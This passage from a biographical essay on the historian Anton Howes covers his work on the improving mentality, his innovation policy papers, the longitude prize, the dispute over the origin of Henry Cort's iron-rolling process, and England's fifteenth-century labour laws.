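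In Part III, Howes answers the question in his title by saying that people rarely try to improve things, so "low-hanging fruit can be left on the tree for decades or even centuries", a line the journalist Derek Thompson picked out. This is the improving mentality again, and it fits the long gap between Hero in the first century and de Ayanz in 1606 better than it fits the seventeenth century. De Ayanz, Kalthoff, William Petty and the Marquess of Worcester were all trying to raise water with steam, but they didn't produce an engine that came into wide use. One obstacle, which Howes himself mentions, was that boilers and pipes of the 1690s could not take much pressure.

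Demand is another factor. In ACOUP's *Why No Roman Industrial Revolution?* (2022), the historian Bret Devereaux argues that the Roman economy was complex but still fundamentally agrarian, with a farming society's outlook and attitude to risk. Howes accepts part of the economic case. He told the Works in Progress podcast that Newcomen's engine was most profitable at coal mines, where it helped to bring up its own fuel. A Roman with an improving mentality but no coal mine would have had much less reason to build such an engine.

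The series also led to smaller corrections. In *Sweet on Savery*, Howes reported that there is no evidence for the common claim that Savery was a military engineer. He also found that in 1702, over eighty years before Watt, Savery was working out how many horses an engine could replace. He had come across such passages while researching the history of energy with a company called Carbon Upcycling. In much of the newsletter, Howes similarly checks a familiar story against the original documents and publishes before he has finished.

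### Policy work at The Entrepreneurs Network

Howes joined The Entrepreneurs Network, a London think tank on policy for entrepreneurs, as head of innovation research in 2020. His first large paper there was *Fixing Copyright* (2021). Copyright begins automatically when someone creates a work and usually lasts for generations after the creator's death. Howes argued that most people break copyright law without meaning to, and that this had mattered little only because hardly anyone enforced the law, which automated enforcement was about to change.

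According to The Entrepreneurs Network, Howes wanted people to be free to copy works they own into another format for personal use. He also wanted to let businesses, not only non-commercial researchers, use software to extract information from copyrighted material, a practice known as text-and-data mining. He also proposed limiting liability for using certain "orphan works", whose owners nobody can trace.

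Two official reviews, Gowers in 2006 and Hargreaves in 2011, had recommended many such changes, but Startups Magazine reported that governments had carried them out only partly or not at all. Howes hoped that Brexit would give Britain room to act. His advice on text-and-data mining had still not been taken when he later wrote a short paper on its use for training AI. The Entrepreneurs Network introduced the paper by saying that the law on commercial mining was still very uncertain and that other countries had moved faster.

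Howes drew more on history in *Honours for Innovators* (2021), written with the journalist Ned Donovan. They proposed a new order of chivalry, the Elizabethan Order, modelled on the Order of the British Empire, to honour 273 people a year for innovation. According to The Entrepreneurs Network's *Honours for Innovators Coverage*, their main statistic was that fewer than one in ten appointments to the existing order from 2015 to 2020 went to people in innovation, science, medicine, business and related fields. They left out the lists that rewarded work against Covid-19, which would have raised the share.

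They argued that Britain had once deliberately raised the standing of inventors. George III, George IV and William IV gave inventors their personal patronage, and the now-defunct Royal Guelphic Order occasionally admitted them. Howes also cited the RSA's medals and the Victorian fashion for statues when he spoke to Startups Magazine. As a result, the two authors argued, people came to see invention as an attractive career, socially as well as financially.

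This brings Howes closer than usual to Deirdre McCloskey's theory, since he had argued that inventors appear whether or not society gives them dignity. The two positions are compatible if honours work mainly by publicising inventors to people who have never met one. But then an award's effect depends on how many people notice it, and most might not notice an order with 273 new members a year.

The proposal seems not to have gone beyond the report. The Entrepreneurs Network (TEN) later returned to the subject in a piece called "Medals for Makers". A reader of its newsletter said the panel that decides "may not read TEN reports" and suggested organising nominations under the existing system, which is probably the quicker route.

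In *Academic to Entrepreneur*, Howes, Ives and Dumitriu examined how well universities' technology transfer offices turn research into businesses. They also considered alternatives to the American Bayh-Dole model, under which universities own inventions from publicly funded research. In April 2023 Howes helped to introduce *Operation Innovation*, an essay collection with chapters on research funding, regulation, trade and tax (Howes, Salter and colleagues, 2023). In *Improving Mentality*, The Entrepreneurs Network cited his findings about how inventors inspire one another as a reason to praise entrepreneurs in public, even though nobody can measure the effect.

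### How rulers governed without officials

Howes's first essay for Works in Progress, *How to build a state*, published on 28 August 2020, is about rulers who had no government capable of carrying out their policies. He asks readers to imagine taking the English throne in 1500 and wanting to provide free schools. The schools need funding, but no central agency exists to assess or collect taxes, and the ruler would need such an agency to raise the money to create one.

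Rulers therefore delegated tax collection. Howes's main example is tax farming, in which the ruler let a local noble collect an area's taxes and keep a share. The noble knew the land, and crops are hard to hide. Towns got charters of self-government in return for taxing their own members, because trade is harder than land to tax without consent. Nobles with private armies often got exemptions. These bargains constrained later rulers, who sold monopolies and titles to raise cash without calling Parliament. Howes argues that such practices, which look merely corrupt now, were often the only means available.

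He argues that the way out came when England's monarchs lost control, in the 1650s and again after 1688, because Parliament had the legitimacy to raise taxes and cancel old deals. The French Revolution did the same, ending the tax exemption that Joan of Arc had won for her village more than three centuries earlier.

The general argument is persuasive, but the timing is too neat. England took its customs back from tax farmers in 1671 and its excise in 1683, both under Charles II. Howes later told the Works in Progress podcast about an earlier complication, which is that Henry VIII managed to tax heavily, though he did a great deal of damage. He had local commissioners assess people's goods across the country and taxed those goods at rates like 2.5 or 5 per cent of their value, several years running. Merchants had to sell stock to find the cash, prices fell, and many moved their money into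 land, which cut their tax by about 95 per cent.

### What the longitude rewards did

Howes's next essay for the magazine, *Why innovation prizes fail*, came out on 21 April 2022, and his tribute to Joel Mokyr followed in 2025. In the 2022 essay, Howes challenges the popular story of the clockmaker John Harrison. In 1714 Parliament offered up to £20,000 for a way to find longitude at sea. According to the story, Harrison, a humble artisan, solved the problem with an accurate clock, but jealous astronomers kept the reward from him until the king stepped in. Founders of modern prizes have concluded from this story that a large enough sum will bring a radical solution from an outsider.

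The clock method finds longitude by comparing local noon with noon at the home port. The earth turns 360 degrees in 24 hours, so each hour's difference means 15 degrees of longitude. The full reward required accuracy to half a degree, or two minutes of time. To stay within that limit over a six-week voyage, the clock could gain or lose only about three seconds a day, despite the ship's rolling and changes in temperature.

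People had known both the principle and its main alternative, comparing the moon's position with tables, long before 1714. Isaac Newton called such methods "true in the theory, but difficult to execute". Parliament wanted someone to make one of them work and publish it, although it left room for new ideas.

According to Howes, the £20,000 prize did little. The commissioners, later known as the Board of Longitude, rejected over a hundred poor proposals one by one and did not meet formally for 23 years. They then met to give Harrison money for development from a much smaller budget, and they went on funding him for three decades. Tobias Mayer, whose lunar tables made the other method practical, was born nine years after the Act and wrote to Britain only because his friends kept pressing him. The board later paid for surveys, better instruments and the annual *Nautical Almanac*. Howes compares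 the board to a modern research funder that happened to have a prize attached.

Nevil Maskelyne, the villain of the popular story, had good reason to ask for more data. He had tested the lunar method at sea and knew it was cheaper than a clock and would not break down.

Howes concludes that prizes suit refinements. When people already know roughly how to solve a problem, a prize can set a clear benchmark and reward progress towards it, but when nobody knows, the organisers can't say what to measure. His modern example is CASP, a competition held every two years since 1994 to predict the shapes of proteins, which has brought large improvements with hardly any prize money. (CASP's most famous result, the leap in accuracy by the AI system AlphaFold in 2020, looks more like a breakthrough, so the distinction between refinements and breakthroughs is not very clear.) He also recommends using prizes,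 as the RSA did with its premiums, to reward work that patents don't, and suggests rigorous trials of green tea or activated charcoal, which no drug company can patent.

He had been more positive about big prizes a year earlier, when he told Yeoh that larger ones were better because money brings prestige. He said Elon Musk's $100 million prize for removing carbon dioxide would probably have a big impact, though even then he worried that prizes only change what inventors work on. By 2022 that worry had become his main argument. He argued that innovators are rare and that an extra prize draws some of them away from other work.

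The best evidence against him is on this point, in *Inducement Prizes and Innovation*, a study of the prizes awarded at the Royal Agricultural Society of England's annual competitions between 1839 and 1939. The prizes had a large effect on the number of competitors and also improved the quality of patents at the time. The effect on patents was clearest in periods when the society rotated the prize categories on a fixed schedule, which suggests that the result did not come from picking fields that were already booming. The researchers also found that inventors moving over from other work could not account for the gains.

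That is a serious problem for the claim that prizes merely redirect invention. It weakens Howes's practical advice less, because medals mattered more than money in these competitions, as they had for the RSA's landowners, and a yearly contest in set categories is much closer to what he recommends than a single enormous reward.

Challenge Works, which organises prizes, also makes an economic argument for them in *10 Must-Reads on Prizes* (2026). The funder pays only for success and needn't guess the cost or choose the method, which inventors understand better. This helps the funder, but it leaves inventors to pay for their own failures, which Harrison could not have done for thirty years. The modern Longitude Prize, £8 million for a test to help slow antibiotic resistance, was still unclaimed after eight years when Howes wrote. A Swedish company won it in 2024, so big prizes can work for funders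 who are prepared to wait.

### Progress studies and whether innovation is slowing

Cowen and Patrick Collison, a founder of the payments company Stripe, gave progress studies its name in 2019, the year the newsletter began. Howes told Yeoh the name had been useful because it gave people already interested in the subject a shared label for their work. He shares the movement's main beliefs, that technological progress has made life much better and that people can learn how to get more of it. Sam Bowman, an editor of Works in Progress, introduced him on the magazine's podcast as more or less the movement's intellectual leader. Ben Southwood, another editor, said Howes had converted him ten years before.

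Howes disagrees with many of them about whether innovation has slowed. Cowen argued in *The Great Stagnation* (2011) that it has. The economist Robert Gordon argues that electricity, running water and the car transformed daily life in a way that could happen only once, and that American productivity has mostly grown more slowly since about 1970. Howes thinks there is more innovation than ever. He concedes to Gordon that radically new household goods may be arriving less often, but he sees constant improvement in materials, logistics, food and treatments for rare diseases.

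He explains the weak growth figures with what he calls the paradox of progress. Textiles made up at least 15 per cent of the British economy in the eighteenth century, so a 10 per cent improvement across the industry would have added about 1.5 per cent to national output. In China, the largest textile exporter today, he puts the share at about 7 per cent, so the same improvement would add 0.7 per cent. Invention keeps dividing the economy into more specialised industries, so each advance adds less to total output. Official statistics also miss many gains in quality, because it is hard to compare a new television with an old one.

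The paradox is a good reason not to judge inventiveness by GDP, but it doesn't answer Gordon's argument, which is about how fast living standards rise. If each improvement now affects a smaller part of the economy, living standards will rise more slowly unless the number of improvements grows enough to compensate. Howes hasn't counted modern innovators as he counted those before 1851, so he can't show that it has. Statistics also missed gains in quality in the past, so these gains could explain a slowdown only if statistics now miss more of them.

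Howes doesn't want the movement to stop worrying about stagnation, which he told Yeoh might be "a useful myth", since people who fear it may bring new technology forward. But a wrong diagnosis could lead to the wrong remedy. Someone who thinks ideas are running out will want more money for research, whereas Howes's theory implies that more people should meet an inventor.

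## The Cort dispute, later research and present roles, 2023 to 2026

In 2023 Howes became involved in a dispute about Henry Cort, an English ironmaster whose methods made wrought iron cheap. Pig iron, which comes straight from a blast furnace, contains so much carbon that it cracks under a hammer. Ironworkers had to burn the carbon out and then hammer the metal into bars, which was slow. Cort patented two improvements. The first, in 1783, was to heat bundles of scrap iron until they were white-hot and squeeze them into bars between grooved rollers. The second, in 1784, was puddling, in which pig iron melts in a reverberatory furnace, where the flames reach the metal but the coal doesn't touch it. A worker stirs the liquid to burn off the carbon, and the iron thickens into lumps as it becomes purer. The two methods together are known as the Cort process, and puddling was the more important.

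### The claim about Reeder's foundry

Jenny Bulstrode, a historian of technology at University College London, argued in *Black metallurgists and the making of the industrial revolution* (2023) that Cort had taken the rolling method from Jamaica. She credited it to 76 Black metalworkers, many of them enslaved, at John Reeder's foundry near Morant Bay. The journal History and Technology published her article in June, and newspapers soon covered it. The Taipei Times (2023) reported that letters, shipping records and old newspapers had revealed the true inventors, and Bulstrode wrote about it herself for the Jamaica Gleaner (2023).

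Bulstrode began with the workers' skills. More than half the captives whom slave traders shipped to Jamaica came through the Gold Coast and the Bight of Biafra, both regions with long traditions of ironworking. Reeder knew nothing about the trade when he set up the foundry in 1772. He brought 60 white ironworkers from England to train his workforce, and within a few years he had dismissed all but two. By 1781 the foundry was producing bar iron and making £4,000 a year. Bulstrode argued that people who worked on sugar estates knew how to feed bundles of cane through a mill's grooved rollers, and that in West Africa bundles of iron blades served as currency and sealed alliances. She concluded that the metalworkers had bundled scrap in the same way, heated it and rolled it.

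Cort, whose ironworks was near Portsmouth, badly needed such a method. He had agreed to supply the navy with iron hoops for its masts and take its old hoops in exchange, and by January 1781 he had lost nearly £10,000. That same month, in Jamaica, a man called Kwasi killed a famous outlaw, Three-Finger Jack. Kwasi was a Maroon, a member of the free communities that people escaping slavery had set up in the mountains, and had just been baptised John Reeder. Bulstrode thought that Kwasi worked at the foundry, and that people who heard about the killing would therefore have heard about the foundry too.

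In her original version, Cort's relative John Cort, master of a merchant ship, brought the story to Portsmouth in November 1781. The next spring the governor of Jamaica had the foundry demolished, and navy ships took away anything an enemy could use. In December 1782 Cort told James Watt he had found "some grand secret in the making of Iron", and about three weeks later he applied for his patent.

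### Checking the links

Howes answered on 7 July 2023 with a post called "Cort Case". His main objection, as he later summed it up in Age of Invention, was that Bulstrode had given no evidence of any invention at the foundry. Oliver Jelf, who was finishing a master's thesis, then checked and transcribed her main sources and contacted Howes. Jelf made most of the detailed case against Bulstrode. He put a paper online that year, and the journal Historical Metallurgy later published it as *The origin of Henry Cort's iron-rolling process* (2025).

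The rollers matter most, because without them Cort had nothing to steal. Bulstrode cites two documents as evidence for them. A deed of 1772 mentions water-powered mills for making iron, but the water could equally have driven hammers or bellows. A memoir that Reeder's daughter wrote in about 1850 does not mention rollers.

Howes also objected that a sugar mill had the wrong kind of roller. Sugar rollers usually stood upright, with grooves running down their length, while Cort's lay flat, with grooves running round them so that a hot bar could pass along a groove and take its shape. Iron fed into a sugar mill would presumably have come out ridged. Cort was also not the first to think of rolling iron in grooves. John van Laun, in *Comment to Dr Jenny Bulstrode's paper*, cites a 1728 patent for passing bars between rollers with "notches or furrows".

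The best evidence for Bulstrode's argument is that Reeder's petitions mention machinery for making bar iron. Jelf thinks this meant a furnace and a water-powered hammer, the usual British equipment. A forge in Cumberland was already turning scrap into bars in 1753. Reeder's profits are easy to explain without a new process, since he paid most of his workers nothing and had no competitors on the island.

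Reeder's own silence is harder to explain away. He never mentioned a new way of making iron, or a theft by Cort, though he patented a vessel for clarifying cane juice in 1786 and spent the rest of his life seeking compensation for the foundry. He needed the money, and he would surely have claimed any invention by his workers as his own.

The story of the voyage was wrong. John Cort's ship, the Abby, left Jamaica in a convoy with a warship, the Princess Royal, and parted from it in mid-Atlantic on 6 November 1781. The warship, leaking and short of food, reached Portsmouth on 21 November, the same day the Abby reached Lancaster, in north-west England. Bulstrode had attributed the warship's troubles to the Abby, although one of the newspapers she cited reported the Abby's arrival at Lancaster. Only Kwasi's new name connects him with the foundry.

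Bulstrode's account of the demolition has similar problems. The governor, Archibald Campbell, was expecting a French and Spanish force of 30,000 troops and had fewer than 12,000 defenders. Bulstrode argued that he also feared armed Black Jamaicans, who would become "formidable" if they held the mountains. But in the passage she cites, Campbell uses that word to describe an army like his own, holding out there against the invaders. The ships took stock such as howitzers and mortars, and Reeder's 1782 list marks many of these items as returned. In 1783 Reeder was still complaining that his machinery for bar iron would be useless until someone came from England to put it in order, so it can hardly have been in Portsmouth.

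Candice Goucher, who excavated the site, published an account in 1993, and Jelf found no sign in it of a process like Cort's. A contributor to *Jamaica puddling*, a discussion on the Historical Metallurgy Society's forum, also noticed that Goucher made no claim about a rolling mill. The excavation was preliminary, so this absence is weaker evidence than Reeder's papers.

Even if Bulstrode were right about the rollers, that would account for only half of the Cort process. Engelsberg Ideas' *Cort case shows why historical truth matters* says that she doesn't address puddling. This is a little unfair, because she describes the 1784 patent and argues that the furnace technique was already well known. But she doesn't show that anyone at the foundry puddled iron. Van Laun suggests that the workers used something like the Cranage brothers' English process of 1766, which was meant to turn pig iron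 into wrought iron in a coal-fired reverberatory furnace. If so, Reeder's foundry and Cort drew on the same English experiments, though van Laun admits this is unproven.

Some of the suspicion of Cort comes from his background as a navy pay agent who knew little about iron when he took over the works in 1775. Howes's earlier research suggests this is weak grounds for suspicion, since many of the innovators he studied were also outsiders. But almost nothing is documented about how Cort arrived at the invention, beyond a statement in the papers on his life that he experimented with his stock of old hoops until he succeeded.

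None of this means that the Jamaican workers lacked skill. Reeder called many of them "perfect in every branch of the Iron Manufactory", then listed castings, cannon, boilers, anchors and axles. The list limits the praise, and Jelf faults Bulstrode for leaving it out, but the range of work is still impressive.

### The correction and the editors' defence

History and Technology issued a correction in 2023 that named the Princess Royal as the ship that reached Portsmouth. The journal's editors said the change did not affect the argument, because navy ships regularly sailed between Jamaica and Portsmouth and needed ironwork at both ends. But the correction weakens the argument considerably, because it replaces a relative who had a reason to tell Cort about the foundry with sailors who might have heard of it and might have talked to him.

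The editors acknowledged that no source mentions grooved rollers for iron at the foundry. They inferred that the workers used the method because these men made rollers for sugar mills, knew how cane went through them and worked with scrap. Some sugar mills by then had horizontal rollers, which partly answers Howes's objection about the rollers' position but not his point about the direction of the grooves.

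They also argued more broadly that because enslavers wrote most of the records and the patent system served white inventors, a historian who insists on written proof of Black invention may never find any. That is a reasonable warning, and a foundry owner was unlikely to credit enslaved people with an idea. But Reeder had every reason to mention a valuable machine when he was claiming compensation for its loss. The state of the archives may explain why evidence is missing, but it isn't evidence that the invention took place or that Cort heard about it.

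The editors had a fair complaint about one of Howes's claims, that Bulstrode accused Cort of getting the foundry destroyed to remove a competitor. They replied that her article describes no such plot, though Jelf thinks it hints at one. In an interview that Jelf quotes, Bulstrode did say that Cort used "networks of power to put a word in someone's ear", so Howes seems to have mixed up the article and the publicity for it.

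The journal did not withdraw the article, which had over 40,000 views by 2025. The writer Ian Leslie had expected a withdrawal or at least an apology, though he writes in *The End of History* that Howes had warned him a withdrawal was never very likely. On the evidence so far, no documents support any of the main steps in the accusation against Cort.

### Should historians publish their sources?

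Howes thought the affair showed a wider weakness in his field. In *Does History Have a Replication Crisis?*, Howes (2023) borrows the sciences' distinction between replicating a result, which means getting it again from new data, and reproducing it, which means getting it again from the same data and ought to be much easier. He worries that historians' results often can't be reproduced, because hardly anyone checks them.

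His examples include the claim that Britain sent more troops against the Luddites, the machine-breakers of 1812, than it sent to fight Napoleon in the Peninsular War in 1808. Howes had rejected this in 2017, but authors kept repeating it. He also found that a mistranslation from 1869 was the source of the story that Nicolas Appert invented canned food to win a prize from Napoleon. The French government did pay Appert, but over a decade after the invention.

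As a remedy, he proposed in Age of Invention that historians post photographs or transcriptions of any archival source that isn't freely available online. Jelf's transcriptions show the benefit, because anyone can now read Reeder's petitions and judge for themselves. Readers could catch misread documents under this rule, but it wouldn't settle the editors' disagreement with their critics about how far a historian may go beyond the documents. The rule should also apply to Howes's own spreadsheet of innovators. He returned to the subject in another essay, "Open History", and discussed all three pieces in *Replicating History* (2025), on the podcast Historically Thinking.

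### A prison for servants

Howes's later research deals more with why England was so backward before the Industrial Revolution. In *The Century-Long Depression*, which he published in Age of Invention on 26 August 2025, he argues that laws against high wages held the country back throughout the fifteenth century.

The Black Death killed about half the population in the 1340s but left all the coins, so there was twice as much money per head, and prices and wages rose. In 1349 Edward III banned anyone from charging more than before. He also ordered able-bodied people without a farm or business of their own to work for the first employer who asked. A statute of 1351 set national maximum wages and let villages put the fines towards their taxes. The next year juries in Essex accused over 7,500 workers, about 15 per cent of the county's adults, and the fines covered more than half of its tax bill.

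Parliament kept closing the loopholes workers found. From 1388 nobody could leave their district without a sealed letter, a kind of internal passport, and anyone who had worked on a farm before the age of 12 had to stay in farming. Howes believes he is the first to properly notice a clause in the same law that tied town wages to farm wages. By 1445 a single justice of the peace could question and imprison people who refused to serve on the legal terms, without waiting for the regular court sessions.

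Most historians think that enforcement collapsed in the 1360s. Howes draws the opposite conclusion from much of the same evidence. Employers complained that their workers loafed, demanded fresh meat and good ale, and dressed in fur. He argues that employers wouldn't have needed to offer such things if they had simply broken the law and paid more cash. He compares them to American airlines, which competed by offering cocktail bars and piano lounges when regulation stopped them from cutting fares. The comparison is ingenious and, for the fourteenth century, fairly convincing.

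Howes has less evidence for the fifteenth century. Few court cases survive, and he treats them as a small fraction of the total because justices dealt with other cases on the spot. He can read a shortage of cases as either obedience or lost records, so the court evidence could hardly count against his argument. He does have other evidence that the labour laws still mattered. In 1449 the clergy secured a pardon for taking excess pay along with one for rape, and in 1450 rebels in Kent included the laws among their grievances. But some employers' accounts show wages above the limits of 1445.

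In 1500 England still had less than half its pre-plague population, while France, Italy and the Low Countries had recovered fairly quickly. One recent explanation is that England kept so much precious metal in its coins that it was always short of them. On this account, the shortage hurt trade and left people without work, so they married less and had fewer children. Howes adds that England kept to this policy because a weaker currency would have raised prices and made the wage limits impossible to maintain. When Parliament asked for weaker coins in 1445, the government tightened the labour laws instead. This is only one episode, and Howes admits that the sources rarely discuss the reasoning behind the policy. His only close parallel is Norway, which also avoided weakening its currency and recovered even more slowly.

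Low pay itself is also hard to blame. Howes notes that money wages hardly rose before the 1490s, but prices slumped between about 1440 and 1470, so the same wage would have bought more. If people put off marriage in those decades, a lack of work is a more likely reason than the wage limits. A lack of work is at least as consistent with the shortage of coins as with the labour laws.

### Henry VIII and an unlikely country

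The Works in Progress podcast released *How Henry VIII accidentally started the Industrial Revolution, with Anton Howes* (2025) a month before the essay on wages came out. Howes argued that Henry left the country an economic backwater and the least likely place for an Industrial Revolution, and that a small group who understood its problems then turned it round. The essay leads up to the same period, and Howes ends it by saying that England suffered badly in the sixteenth century when it tried to weaken the currency while keeping the labour laws.

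This agrees with his older view that England was technologically backward in the 1540s and that the improving mentality came from abroad. It also gives him a new argument against explanations based on expensive labour. A legal limit on wages keeps official pay low but makes workers hard to find, which gives employers a good reason to want machines. Yet England had nearly two centuries of such shortages and was still behind its neighbours. Robert Allen could reply that his high-wage theory also needs cheap coal and a large market.

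The new research does, however, give more weight to an idea Howes had earlier rejected: Deirdre McCloskey's view that growth comes when society removes an obstacle, like lifting a rock off a lawn. The labour laws look very much like such an obstacle. A law of 1406 barred families whose land brought in less than £1 a year from apprenticing their children to any trade but farming. If such rules held England back for a century, some of the growth after 1550 may have been recovery, and some of the new inventors may have been people who could at last enter a trade. Howes can still answer that recovery would only have brought England level with France or the Netherlands, and that overtaking them required something more.

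### Present roles

Howes has also studied salt. In the Mercatus Center's *Anton Howes on Trade, Innovation, and the Forgotten History of Salt*, he discussed the salt trade in India and how innovations spread, stagnate and sometimes disappear. The interviewer, Shruti Rajagopalan, introduced him as head of innovation research at The Entrepreneurs Network, a title many older biographies also give. The think tank now lists him as a former holder of that post, though it is not clear when he left.

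His connection with the RSA has lasted longer. Rajagopalan called him its historian-in-residence, and in March 2025 Historically Thinking introduced him as the RSA's official historian, which is probably the same post. He was still writing Age of Invention in late 2025. His book on the causes of the Industrial Revolution appears unfinished.
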